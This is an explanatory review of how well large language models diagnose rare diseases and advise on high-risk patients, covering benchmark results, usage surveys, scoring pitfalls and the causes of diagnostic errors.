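# Patient safety when language models advise on rare diseases and high-risk patients

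## What rare diseases, high-risk patients and AI decision support are

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large amounts of text that write answers to questions asked in ordinary language. Doctors now ask them for possible diagnoses, treatment plans and summaries of research. An LLM used this way is a form of clinical decision support, which is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or recommendations but leaves the decision to the clinician.

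Bad medical advice is more dangerous for two groups of patients. People with rare diseases have conditions that few doctors have seen and little has been written about, so doctors and models both have less information to work from. High-risk patients may have common illnesses, but pregnancy, failing kidneys or another vulnerability makes an ordinary error more harmful to them.

### Rare diseases

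A disease counts as rare when its prevalence is below a legal threshold, which differs from place to place. *Patient and Family Perspectives on Generative AI Tools in Rare Diseases* (Blease, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives the European Union's limit as fewer than 1 in 2,000 people and the American limit as fewer than 200,000 people nationwide. Japan's limit is fewer than 50,000 people. As rates, the American limit is roughly 1 in 1,700 and the Japanese limit roughly 1 in 2,500, both close to the European one.

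Rare diseases are common when counted together. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, reports that they affect more than 300 million people. Blease and colleagues give 10% of the world's population, or about 500 million people, though a tenth of the world would be over 800 million. They count about 7,000 conditions, of which some 350 account for around 80% of diagnoses. An AI model could therefore test well on those 350 and still be of little use for the thousands of others. Researchers also describe about 250 new rare diseases a year, more than any doctor can keep up with. A model cannot draw on a disease described after its training ended unless it can look it up.

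Many patients go through what the *Nature* paper calls a "diagnostic odyssey", which often lasts more than five years and involves repeated referrals, misdiagnoses and unnecessary interventions. Blease and colleagues cite an Australian study in which about 30% of patients waited between 5 and 30 years for a definitive diagnosis. They also surveyed 115 patients and parents, who reported seeing an average of 7.3 health professionals before getting a correct diagnosis, though the number varied widely and a few extreme cases probably raised the average. Sixteen respondents had waited more than ten years for a diagnosis, while 45 had received one within a year.

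Fewer than 10% of rare diseases have a treatment that changes their course, so a correct diagnosis often does not lead to a cure. It can still allow doctors to stop treating the patient for the wrong disease.

### High-risk patients

A high-risk patient is one for whom an ordinary error is unusually likely to cause serious harm. Three short examples:

- A woman with epilepsy is in early pregnancy. Valproate controls seizures well, and it can cause malformations in the fetus.
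- A man with kidney failure has severe pain. A standard dose of morphine leaves breakdown products that his kidneys cannot clear, and as they build up they can slow his breathing dangerously.
- A woman of 80 takes a dozen medicines, among them the blood thinner warfarin. A common antibiotic for her urinary infection, co-trimoxazole, strengthens the warfarin and can make her bleed.

Each of these drugs would be a reasonable choice for another patient, so the advice looks normal and the error is hard to spot. The two groups also overlap, because a rare disease can itself make a standard drug dangerous.

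### Terms for judging the advice

A hypothetical 29-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with severe abdominal pain for the fourth time in two years. Her scans are normal, and the appendix a surgeon removed on her first visit was healthy. Now her arms are weak, her blood sodium is low and her urine darkens when it stands. She has acute intermittent porphyria, a rare inherited disorder. Chemicals the body uses to make haem, the iron-carrying part of haemoglobin, build up, leading to attacks of pain and nerve damage. A urine test for one of those chemicals, porphobilinogen, would strongly indicate the diagnosis.

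Her doctor describes the case to an LLM, which returns a differential diagnosis. This is a list of conditions that could explain a patient's findings, usually ranked by likelihood. Suppose the LLM ranks irritable bowel syndrome first, endometriosis second and porphyria third.

Researchers score such lists by recall at k, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k suggestions:

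recall at k = (cases with the correct diagnosis in the first k places) ÷ (all cases)

This patient counts as a miss at k = 1 and as a hit at k = 3. Suppose a test has 100 patients, and the model ranks the right disease first for 50 of them, second or third for 20, and between fourth and tenth for 10. Recall is then 50% at k = 1, 70% at k = 3 and 80% at k = 10. A reader who sees only the last figure may overestimate how useful the model is, since a busy doctor may not read to the tenth line. Recall also doesn't measure the tests and worry that wrong suggestions cause.

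Advice about what to do next can contain errors of omission and errors of commission. An error of omission is a failure to recommend something the patient needs, here the porphobilinogen test. An error of commission is a recommendation of something inappropriate or harmful, such as giving the woman phenytoin for a seizure, since this long-established seizure drug can worsen porphyria. Omissions are probably harder to notice, because every line of the answer may be correct. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark built from 100 real consultations in which physicians had put questions to specialists. A panel of doctors rated whether the benefit of each possible action, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, outweighs its harm, and how badly a wrong choice could hurt the patient. The ratings cover both kinds of error.

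### The tools doctors use

General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude accept almost anything a doctor types or pastes in. Their answers are based on what the model learned in training and, in some set-ups, on a web search. If an answer doesn't cite sources, a doctor can't quickly tell where a particular claim came from.

Some clinical tools try to fix this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model first fetches documents and then bases its answer on them. The best-known is OpenEvidence. According to the review *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, it works from curated sources and cites them explicitly. O'Reilly (2026) reports in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* that an agreement with the JAMA Network lets OpenEvidence use the full text of that publisher's medical journals. Such tools can fetch plenty of guidelines and trials for a common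 illness, but there may be only a few case reports for a very rare one, and the answers can be no better than the documents the tools find.

Some developers build systems for rare diseases alone. DeepRare, the subject of the *Nature* paper, coordinates several LLM-driven components with more than 40 specialised tools and knowledge sources. It takes free-text descriptions, genetic test results and phenotype terms, which are standard labels for clinical findings, usually from the Human Phenotype Ontology. It returns a ranked list of diagnoses with reasoning linked to medical evidence. In tests on phenotype terms, it ranked the correct diagnosis first in an average of 57% of cases.

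Phenotype-matching software is older and doesn't use a language model. Exomiser, a widely used example, starts from a file of the patient's genetic variants (the places where her DNA differs from a reference sequence) and a list of her phenotype terms. It first filters out variants that are too common to cause a rare disease, that probably do not damage a gene, or that do not fit the way the disease would run in the family. It then scores each remaining gene by how closely the patient's findings match those recorded for human diseases linked to that gene and for mice and zebrafish with a fault in it. Finally, it combines this score with the evidence from the variants to rank the genes.

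The matching gives unusual findings more weight. A standard weight for a term is −log₂(p), where p is the share of catalogued diseases that have it. A finding recorded in one disease in four gets a weight of 2, and one recorded in one disease in a thousand gets about 10. A strange urine colour therefore counts for much more than vague abdominal pain. Exomiser writes no prose, so it cannot make up a reference. It can still rank the wrong gene first, and its results depend heavily on someone choosing good phenotype terms.

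### How many doctors use AI

Physicians' use of AI has grown fast. In the American Medical Association's (AMA) *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted early that year with 1,692 US physicians, 72% had at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024. O'Reilly, writing for the AMA's own news service, reports an "81% use rate", but in the survey that figure covers "any awareness or use" and includes 9% who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. Much of this use is for paperwork. The uses closest to medical advice were summaries of research and standards of care, at 39% (13% in 2024), and help with diagnosis, at 17% (12% in 2024).

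Doximity, which runs an online network for doctors and offers them AI tools, found somewhat lower use than the AMA but also a steep rise. In its *2026 AI Report* (2026), the share of physicians using AI in their practice rose from 47% in spring 2025 to 63% the following winter. By November 2026, more than half said they used it every day, according to another Doximity survey described in *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026).

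Usage logs are a better guide to what clinicians ask. A study published in *JAMA* in October 2026 covered some 950,000 US physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants on OpenEvidence. According to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, and users sent about 270 million queries in total. Diagnosis made up 13.9% of these, which would be more than 37 million.

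Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) describes a study in which 35% to 88% of clinicians' questions fell outside their own field, depending on the specialty, with emergency medicine highest. This may be the most important figure for rare diseases, since the first doctor to see such a patient is seldom an expert in the condition. The essay also notes that three of the study's authors came from OpenEvidence and that the study did not examine whether the answers were right or whether care improved.

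OpenEvidence estimates that 40% of US doctors use its product daily, a figure O'Reilly repeats. This is hard to reconcile with the AMA's finding that 39% used any AI for research summaries. The questions differ, so both figures could be true, but the company's estimate warrants some caution.

### What patients and parents report

Patients and families use these tools too. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Blease and colleagues surveyed 115 people, mostly in the United States, of whom 74 were parents or guardians of a child with a rare disease and 41 were patients. Sixty-three had used generative AI in connection with the disease, most often to look for treatments or clinical trials (53 people) or to interpret test results and medical notes (37). Twenty-eight had asked for possible diagnoses. Thirty-seven said AI had influenced their medical decisions, ten of them strongly.

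Only 11 respondents credited AI with contributing to a formal diagnosis. One patient had entered years of test results and doctors' notes into ChatGPT, which named the disease that a specialist later confirmed. But ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and only 22 respondents had received a diagnosis since 2023, so most couldn't have used it while they were searching for one. The low number is therefore weak evidence about what such tools could do for someone still undiagnosed.

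Seven people, or 6%, reported "harm or negative outcomes" from AI advice. If all seven were users, which seems likely, the rate among users is 11%. The survey was anonymous, so nobody could check these reports against medical records, and a "negative outcome" need not be an injury. In written comments, which did not necessarily come from the same seven people, respondents described errors that included nonexistent references and wrong information about a therapy. One parent reported that AI had mistaken a frameshift in a genetic report (a change that garbles the rest of the gene's instructions) for a nonsense variant (one that inserts a stop signal), an error few parents would catch. Another respondent complained of getting "information that is popular, but not accurate".

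The researchers used a convenience sample of people who answered an invitation sent through two American rare-disease networks. Three-quarters of them had a university degree. They probably use AI more than most. In an earlier US survey with random sampling, cited by Blease and colleagues, 38% of people in rare-disease households had used AI tools to learn about a condition or its treatment. The respondents may also be better at catching mistakes, in which case the 6% would be too low for patients in general.

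Only 23 respondents had discussed AI-generated information with a health professional. In the AMA survey, 29% of physicians said that no patient had ever told them about using AI.

### The path of an error

An error can enter at several points between the patient and the treatment. The woman with porphyria can illustrate all five.

1. **Record.** The nurse's note leaves out the dark urine, and an old entry reads "irritable bowel syndrome". The model has no other view of the patient.
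2. **Model.** Even with a complete record, the LLM may favour a common disease that fills its training text, or produce a hallucination, a fact or finding stated without any basis.
3. **Suggestion.** The doctor receives a ranked list and a plan. The porphobilinogen test may be missing from it, or phenytoin may be there. Benchmarks such as NOHARM score this output, so the errors they count are potential harm and not injured patients.
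4. **Clinician.** The doctor accepts the suggestion, checks it or throws it out. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, works against the checking, and Wu and colleagues warn that errors slip through more easily when a model is usually right.
5. **Action.** The hospital runs the urine test or sends her home; a nurse gives the phenytoin or a safer drug. Only at this point can the error injure her. If she goes home with "irritable bowel syndrome" written in her chart once more, the next doctor to consult a model will start from that record.

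## How often language models find a rare disease

Across different tests, LLMs rank the correct rare disease first in anywhere from fewer than one in ten cases to nine in ten. This variation probably comes more from differences between the tests than between the models. LLMs do well on short, tidy descriptions of fairly well-known conditions, and badly on patients whom specialists have already failed to diagnose. Letting the model search for information helps a great deal on published cases, but has so far helped much less with those undiagnosed patients.

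### Published cases

Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, compared seven LLMs with Exomiser on 5,213 solved cases from 726 publications, covering 378 genetic diseases. Each case was a phenopacket, a standard file that lists a patient's findings as phenotype terms, with 16 terms on average. A program turned each file into a short prompt giving the patient's sex, age and findings, including findings that doctors had looked for but not seen. Exomiser used the same files, and no system received genetic data.

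The best LLM, OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser. The gap was wider for the top ten suggestions, which included the right disease in 36.8% of cases for o1-preview and 58.5% for Exomiser. If o1-preview didn't list the disease near the top, it usually didn't list it at all, which limits what a doctor gains by reading further down the list. The three LLMs built for medicine did worse than all four general-purpose ones.

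The set-up favours Exomiser in some ways. Phenotype terms are its normal input, and some of the researchers belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed it. Its disease profiles also come from the medical literature, quite possibly including some of these same papers. But Exomiser had no sequencing data here, which is its best evidence. In an earlier test that Reese and colleagues cite, it had sequencing data for 4,877 solved cases from Britain's 100,000 Genomes Project and ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of them. A clinic that already has a patient's sequence would do much worse by asking a chatbot instead.

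The journal version came out in February 2026, about 17 months after o1-preview was released. The result is therefore best read as applying to LLMs from 2024 and early 2025 that worked from memory.

### Systems that search before they answer

DeepRare, the multi-part system introduced above, doesn't rely on memory alone. Its full description in *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* sets out roughly these steps:

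1. **Standardise the findings.** An LLM picks out findings from the doctor's free text. A second program matches each one to the nearest phenotype term and drops any finding without a close match.
2. **Gather evidence.** The system searches the web, the medical literature and catalogues of rare diseases. It also looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 solved cases. Two older phenotype-matching tools and an LLM add their own suggestions.
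3. **Add the genes.** If the doctor has supplied a file of genetic variants, Exomiser ranks them. The central LLM, by default DeepSeek-V3, combines that ranking with the other evidence.
4. **Check the draft list.** The central LLM drafts a list of diseases, looks each one up and strikes out those that don't fit. If none survives, the system starts again with a wider search.
5. **Explain the answer.** The LLM writes a rationale with references for each remaining disease, and the software removes links that don't work.

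The steps in DeepRare matter more than the choice of LLM. On average across five public collections of cases, GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 26% of cases when it worked alone and in 55% when it ran inside DeepRare. Other LLMs improved by similar amounts.

With genetic data, DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 69.1% of 168 patients at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai, compared with 55.9% for Exomiser. At a children's hospital in Hunan, the figures were 63.6% and 58.0% of 162 patients. That is a difference of about 22 patients in Shanghai and 9 in Hunan. DeepRare includes Exomiser, so these differences measure what the rest of the system adds. Genetic data made a larger difference, since DeepRare ranked the right disease first for 39.9% of the Shanghai group and 33.3% in Hunan when it had phenotype terms alone.

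The developers also compared DeepRare with five physicians who each had at least ten years' experience in rare diseases and could use search engines but no AI. On 163 cases from Xinhua Hospital, DeepRare ranked the right disease first 64.4% of the time, and the physicians did so 54.6% of the time on average. The right disease was among DeepRare's top five diagnoses in 78.5% of cases, compared with 65.6% for the physicians.

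This is a good result for DeepRare, with some reservations. The physicians saw only a list of phenotype terms, whereas in practice they could question and examine the patient. The researchers started with 200 cases and dropped those that physicians thought contained too little information, which are the cases where a doctor would most need help. DeepRare's case bank also held 4,845 earlier records from the same hospital, which may have given it an advantage on local patients that it would not have elsewhere.

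Ten rare-disease specialists checked DeepRare's references for 180 cases, with three specialists reviewing each case. On average, they judged 95.4% of the references to be reliable and relevant. The rest included links to pages that don't exist and sources about the wrong disease. DeepRare has a step for deleting dead links, so either the step missed some or the developers added it later. The paper's abstract describes the result as agreement on "reasoning chains", but the specialists were grading references, so 95.4% is not the chance that the diagnosis is right or that each step of the argument holds.

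*Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes liteOdyssey, a newer system in which an ordinary LLM follows a written diagnostic procedure and consults public databases and the medical literature. It does not use a bank of solved cases. The team developed the procedure on 50 cases. One LLM worked through them, a second looked for errors in its reasoning, and clinicians decided which corrections to keep.

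OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ranked the right disease first in 26.5% of 1,243 published cases when it worked from memory, and in 59.3% when it used liteOdyssey, a procedure that gives it access to databases and literature. The gain was largest for 150 cases whose disease the researchers couldn't link to Orphanet, a major rare-disease catalogue. Many of these diseases are probably recently discovered or poorly indexed. Under a strict scoring rule, GPT-5.4 alone found 6.0% of them. It found 4.7% with a better prompt, 30.7% with access to the databases and literature, and 60.7% with the full procedure. A much smaller open model did nearly as well as GPT-5.4 on one of the two collections of cases once it had the procedure and the tools. For obscure diseases, access to outside information seems to matter more than the model's memory.

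Nguyen, Gray and colleagues also report that DeepRare's recall at 1 on 370 published cases was 39.5% without its case bank and between 51.6% and 56.0% with it.

### Patients whom other doctors could not diagnose

The Undiagnosed Diseases Network, which the US National Institutes of Health supports, takes patients after ordinary investigation has failed to find a diagnosis. Shyr, Cassini and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Rare Disease Diagnosis at the Undiagnosed Diseases Network*, tested two LLMs on 90 of its patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. Most had been ill since infancy or early childhood, and the median time to the end of their evaluation was 7.6 years. Each model read the patient's intake summary and listed possible diagnoses. Two doctors scored the lists without knowing which model had written each one.

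GPT-4o's list included the exact diagnosis for 12 of 90 patients (13.3%). Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, found it for 9 (10.0%). The network's doctors had found it for 5 (5.6%) in an earlier clinical review. The models got credit for a correct answer anywhere on the list, so they probably ranked it first for fewer patients. GPT-4o's score rises to 23.3% if answers with the right condition but the wrong genetic subtype also count.

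The models beat the doctors only in a narrow sense. The difference was statistically significant for GPT-4o but not for Llama, and the test treated the doctors' 5.6% as a fixed number although it represents only five patients. The network made some of these diagnoses as early as 2016, while the models also learned from medical literature published years later. The network eventually diagnosed all 90 patients, so the 5.6% describes one stage of its work.

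A model with a low hit rate can still be useful if it is cheap to ask. Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *AI tools could shorten diagnostic odyssey for patients with rare diseases* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cost three cents and took five seconds per patient. Following up on its answers costs more. About 87% of its lists of possible diagnoses did not include the correct one, and the lists came with suggestions for further tests.

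Nguyen, Gray and colleagues later ran a larger study at the network, with 515 patients from 15 sites and a newer model, GPT-5.3. Working from memory, GPT-5.3 ranked the right disease first for 16.7% of patients and in the top five for 25.6%. With a version of liteOdyssey adapted to these patients, these rose to 20.4% and 31.8%. Among the 465 patients the team had not used for the adaptation, the share whose disease was ranked first rose from 15.5% to 19.1%. Doctors who didn't know which system had produced each answer confirmed the improvement on a sample of 120 patients.

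The procedure and tools added 33 percentage points on published cases but fewer than 4 on these patients. The obvious explanation is that these patients are harder to diagnose, since many have atypical symptoms or several organs involved. The gap may also exist because liteOdyssey searches the medical literature and could find the very report a published test case was taken from. The team tested on diseases that weren't used in development, but that wouldn't prevent this. Most patients have no published report for a search to find.

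### Ordinary hospital records

Real notes contain far more information than a case report, much of it irrelevant to the diagnosis. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a test from the notes of a Boston hospital. Software searched the records of 1,000 patients for rare diseases, and medical students confirmed them in 145. The researchers then extracted about 128 other findings from each patient's discharge summary, eight times as many as in the cases Reese and colleagues used.

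The researchers tested how well five open models, which anyone can download and run, could name the disease from these lists. Llama 3.3 70B did best, with a recall at 10 of 40.1% when they counted diseases and 35.2% when they counted patients, some of whom had more than one rare disease. Its recall at 1 was about 20%.

These scores may understate how well the models can perform. The students checked that the rare disease was real, but not that it explained the findings. If a man with a long-known rare disease is admitted with pneumonia, his discharge summary will mostly describe the pneumonia, and nobody could identify the rare disease from it. The study also had no doctors take the test for comparison and left out the strongest commercial models.

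Tests of RaDaR, an open model trained specifically for rare diseases, were more encouraging. Chen, Zhou and colleagues trained it on 49,170 published case reports and 104,666 synthetic ones (*A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, 2026). To make a synthetic case, they sampled findings from a disease's catalogue entry, left some out, made others vaguer and mixed in a few from similar diseases. GPT-4o then wrote the case as a story without being given the diagnosis, and corrected obvious mistakes once it was given the diagnosis. RaDaR was also trained to imitate worked reasoning from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. In an experiment with a smaller version of RaDaR, the synthetic cases raised accuracy by about 7 points for diseases that had no real case in the training data.

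The researchers tested RaDaR on the records of 334 patients at four hospitals, three in China and one in Singapore. If a record named the diagnosis, they cut it off just before that point. They measured accuracy as recall at 5, the share of patients whose correct diagnosis was among the model's top five suggestions. At Peking Union Medical College Hospital, the largest of the four, RaDaR scored 66.9% and DeepSeek-R1, a model about twenty times the size, scored 61.8%. At the Singapore hospital, which treats women and children, RaDaR scored only 48.1%.

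For three hospitals, the team repeated the test with phenotype terms in place of the notes, and also ran DeepRare:

| Hospital | Patients | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, phenotype terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 211 | 67% | 35% | 32% |
| Xuanwu | 35 | 73% | 29% | 37% |
| Xijing | 27 | 84% | 56% | 63% |

RaDaR lost between 29 and 44 points on the same patients. This can happen because phenotype terms leave out parts of a patient's history. The terms for the woman with porphyria might be abdominal pain, muscle weakness, low sodium and dark urine. They would leave out that this is her fourth attack in two years and that a surgeon has already removed a healthy appendix. Chen and colleagues also found that software sometimes extracted the wrong terms.

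The table probably overstates how much worse phenotype terms do, because RaDaR was trained on prose and saw few lists. The test also puts DeepRare at a disadvantage, because one of its tools was offline and the team had access to only part of its case bank. Even so, losses this large suggest that doctors should paste in the full history when they can.

The researchers also gave RaDaR the records of 113 patients one visit at a time and allowed it up to ten suggestions at each visit. For 61% of the patients, it listed the final diagnosis before doctors had recorded any suspicion of it. The average lead was 1.9 months. But the model had more chances to be right because it could make new suggestions at every visit, and these figures don't account for the wrong diseases on its lists, which doctors would also have had to consider. RaDaR also improved physicians' accuracy in a randomised trial on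 written cases.

### Why the results conflict

In the meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) pooled 15 studies and found that the models ranked the correct diagnosis first in an average of 43.3% of cases (recall at 1). The results varied so much that this average would be a poor guide to how well a model would do at any one hospital.

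The collection of test cases made the largest difference. Average recall at 1 was 52.0% on RareBench, a set of public cases, and 21.7% on the Phenopacket Store, from which Reese and colleagues drew their cases. Ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than one person in a million, make up 29% of RareBench and 53% of the Phenopacket Store. This link between rarity and lower recall is only suggestive, because the researchers looked for it after seeing the results and found prevalence data for only about half of the Phenopacket Store's diseases. The same system's recall can also vary greatly between collections. DeepRare's recall at 1 ranged from 29% on Boston hospital notes to 73% on a set with many cases of each disease.

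Language models score highest on tidy descriptions of better-known conditions. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, wrote one standardised vignette for each of 40 diseases in China's official catalogue. ChatGPT-5.0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each got 36 right (90%). Mid-career orthopaedic physicians working without AI or reference books averaged 42%, and senior ones averaged 59%. But the catalogue includes only diseases with clear diagnostic rules and an available treatment, which excludes most of the hard ones. According to the meta-analysis, fewer than 2% of the diseases in the catalogue are ultra-rare. Ao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification*, also found that LLMs outperformed physicians, on 152 Chinese cases.

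A benchmark is contaminated when its test cases, or the papers behind them, were in the model's training text. The model may then recall the diagnosis rather than work it out. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues rated this risk as high for 18 of the 19 results they pooled. The exception used case reports published after 2022. Language models working alone scored 16% to 20% on those reports, against 32% to 46% on RareBench, although the two collections have almost the same share of ultra-rare diseases. The gap could be due to contamination or to the newer collection having only one case per disease, and the data can't separate the two explanations.

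The RaDaR and Undiagnosed Diseases Network studies provide a better test because they used private hospital records, although doctors may have published some of those cases. None of the 15 pooled studies followed patients after a model gave its answer.

Chen and colleagues tested RaDaR on published reports cut off at two different points. When the reports stopped before any diagnostic test, the correct disease was among RaDaR's top five suggestions in 42.5% of cases (recall at 5). When they stopped just before the final diagnosis, recall at 5 was 70.3%. The first version is closer to the position of a family doctor, and the second to that of a specialist who has most of the test results.

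GPT-5.3's measured accuracy on the 515 network patients depends on how its answers are scored. It ranked the exact disease first for 16.7% of them. By the doctors' scoring, its list included the exact disease for 26.6% and an exact or very close match for 35.0%. Human graders also disagree with each other. Reese and colleagues used software to match disease names because, in a study they cite of 80 difficult published cases, two graders gave the same score only 66% of the time.

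Small differences between systems can therefore disappear under another scoring rule. On the cases that Reese and colleagues assembled, RaDaR had a recall at 5 of 48.2%, and Chen and colleagues report that it beat Exomiser. In the original study, Exomiser's recall was 46.3% at 3 and 58.5% at 10, so its recall at 5 must be between those figures, and RaDaR's lead is at most 1.9 percentage points.

A model's age seems to matter less than one might expect when it diagnoses from memory using phenotype terms. In *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases from the Phenopacket Store. The figure was 23.6% for o1-preview and 22.9% for the much newer GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.4 sample covered more diseases in fewer cases and was probably harder, so the comparison may understate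 progress.

Results from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network show clearer signs of progress. GPT-4o listed the exact diagnosis for 13.3% of patients and GPT-5.3 for 26.6%, though the two studies covered different groups. The leading models of December 2026 are newer than any of these. Many chatbots can also search the web, which makes them more like DeepRare or liteOdyssey than a model working from memory. A doctor who uses one today may well get better answers than the memory-only scores imply, particularly for a disease already described in print.

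## Why the right diagnosis is missed or a wrong rare disease is suggested

A model can miss a rare disease, often by diagnosing a common one instead, or it can suggest a rare disease that the patient doesn't have. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, because a model that suggests rare diseases more often will catch more of them but also raise more false alarms.

### Too little to learn from

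LLMs learn from text which findings go with which disease, and doctors have written very little about the rarest diseases. If only ten patients with a disease have been described, the eleventh may look quite different from all of them. Missing knowledge probably explains much of the failure on poorly catalogued diseases, since GPT-5.4 identified about ten times as many of them when it used liteOdyssey as when it worked from memory.

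Missing knowledge seems to matter less for better-known diseases. *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* sorts by cause 928 wrong answers that seven LLMs gave on difficult cases with gastrointestinal symptoms. Reviewers attributed 32.3% of Gemini 1.0 Pro's errors to a lack of knowledge, but only 4.2% of GPT-4o's and none of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The stronger models' errors came mostly from ignoring an important clue about the patient (72.9% of GPT-4o's errors) or misreading one (54.7% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's). These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the reviewers had to infer each cause from what the model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

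### The pull towards common diagnoses

An LLM learns how often conditions are mentioned as well as facts about them. Medical text mentions irritable bowel syndrome far more often than acute intermittent porphyria, so the model is more likely to suggest the first when a prompt describes abdominal pain and normal scans. This is usually correct, because most such patients have the common condition. It becomes an error when the record contains something the common condition can't explain, such as urine that darkens when it stands.

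*Deductive Constraint Satisfaction vs. Prevalence Priors* introduces DiagRare, a benchmark that measures the pull toward common diseases. Its 696 vignettes cover 58 diseases and control which findings are present and absent, so that the evidence should determine the diagnosis regardless of how common the disease is. Across the five LLMs tested, the share of cases in which the correct disease was ranked first ranged from 31.6% to 100%.

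The weakest model made 476 errors, and 278 of them were the same common diagnosis, which it gave to patients with 45 unrelated diseases. The paper also expresses this narrowness as entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its answers:

entropy = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of answers that name disease i

A model that named all 58 diseases equally often would score log₂(58), or 5.86 bits. The weakest model scored 3.33 bits, about the same as a model that named only ten diseases, each equally often.

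Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, had a milder form of the problem. It put the right rare disease in its top three 99.7% of the time but ranked it first only 86.3% of the time. In the 13.4% of cases where the right disease was ranked second or third, a doctor who read only the first suggestion would have missed it.

Claude's accuracy rose from 84.5% to 97.0% as the DiagRare vignettes listed more findings as absent, and fell as they listed more as present. This may be because an absent finding can rule out a common disease, while an extra symptom often fits the common disease too. If the result holds for real notes, doctors should tell the model what they looked for and didn't find. Favoring the common disease also doesn't seem to be inherent to LLMs, since one model got every case right, though hospital records are much messier than these vignettes.

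A smaller study found more varied causes. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (Wang, Yang and Guo, 2026) tested four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao 1.5, on 28 cases of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and 28 cases of relapsing polychondritis, a rare autoimmune disease that inflames cartilage. Given only the initial information, the models ranked the correct disease first in 82% to 89% of the COPD cases and 7% to 36% of the relapsing polychondritis cases.

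The models' final answers on relapsing polychondritis, the rare disease, were wrong 55 times, and reviewers found 61 faults behind these errors. In only 9 of the faults, a model had identified signs of the rare disease but still chose a common one. The most common fault, with 21 cases, was neglect of negative evidence, such as a normal laboratory result that should have excluded the model's choice. The two faults may overlap, since a model that favors a common disease would also be likely to overlook a result that excludes it. Rarity also can't account for the whole gap in results between the two diseases, because COPD mainly affects the lungs while relapsing polychondritis can affect several organs at once.

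### Settling on one answer too early

Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before considering enough alternatives. Doctors do this, and the best-known evidence that LLMs do it too comes from *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models ranged from Gemini 1.5 Flash to GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Each case unfolded in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment.

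Every model failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions but fewer than 40% of the final diagnosis questions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI chatbots miss initial diagnoses 80% of the time* gives the best performers a failure rate of 9% on the final diagnosis.

The 80% figure is easy to misread because the scoring was strict. The model had to select every answer that applied, and it failed a question if it missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. A differential with porphyria and four other reasonable diagnoses would fail if it left out a sixth correct one. Suppose a question has six options and a model has a 75% chance of judging each one correctly. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all six right about 18% of the time (0.75⁶) and fails the other 82%.

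Peter Attia MD's *Clinical performance of AI models* reports that the models scored about 75% on the differential when given partial credit. Some accounts of the study omit the distinction between strict and partial-credit scoring. OECD's *AI Chatbots Frequently Misdiagnose Medical Cases, Study Finds* (2026), an AI-generated summary on an incident monitor, reports "incorrect medical diagnoses in over 80% of cases". *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, from the researchers' own institution, Mass General Brigham, errs in the other direction. It credits all 21 models with a correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, which doesn't fit the strict failure rates.

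A gap remains after allowing for the scoring. In Rao and colleagues' regression, accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final-diagnosis questions. They conclude that LLMs "collapse prematurely onto single answers". That may be true, but the failure rate can't establish it, because a list can also fail by being too long. The study also didn't give doctors the test.

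Other studies give mixed evidence on whether models stay with one idea. *Evaluating the Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models* covers 104 cases and three models from 2023, Bard, Claude 2 and GPT-4. On average, 2.4 to 2.7 of a model's suggestions for each case belonged to the same chapter of the international disease classification, which roughly means the same body system. Only 1.2 to 1.4 belonged to the chapter with the right answer. Such a list is mostly variations on one idea, even though it looks like a set of alternatives. But two of the models that Wang and colleagues tested readily revised their diagnoses. DeepSeek-V3 ranked relapsing polychondritis first in 9 of 28 cases at the start, and got 20 right after it received examination and laboratory results. Doubao went from 10 to 22.

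The final-diagnosis scores probably make the models look safer than they are. As Mass General Brigham notes, models received the information for the next stage even if they had failed on the differential. In a clinic, the differential often determines what information comes next. The woman with porphyria will have a porphobilinogen result only if someone has thought of porphyria, and if nobody has, the mistake won't be corrected later.

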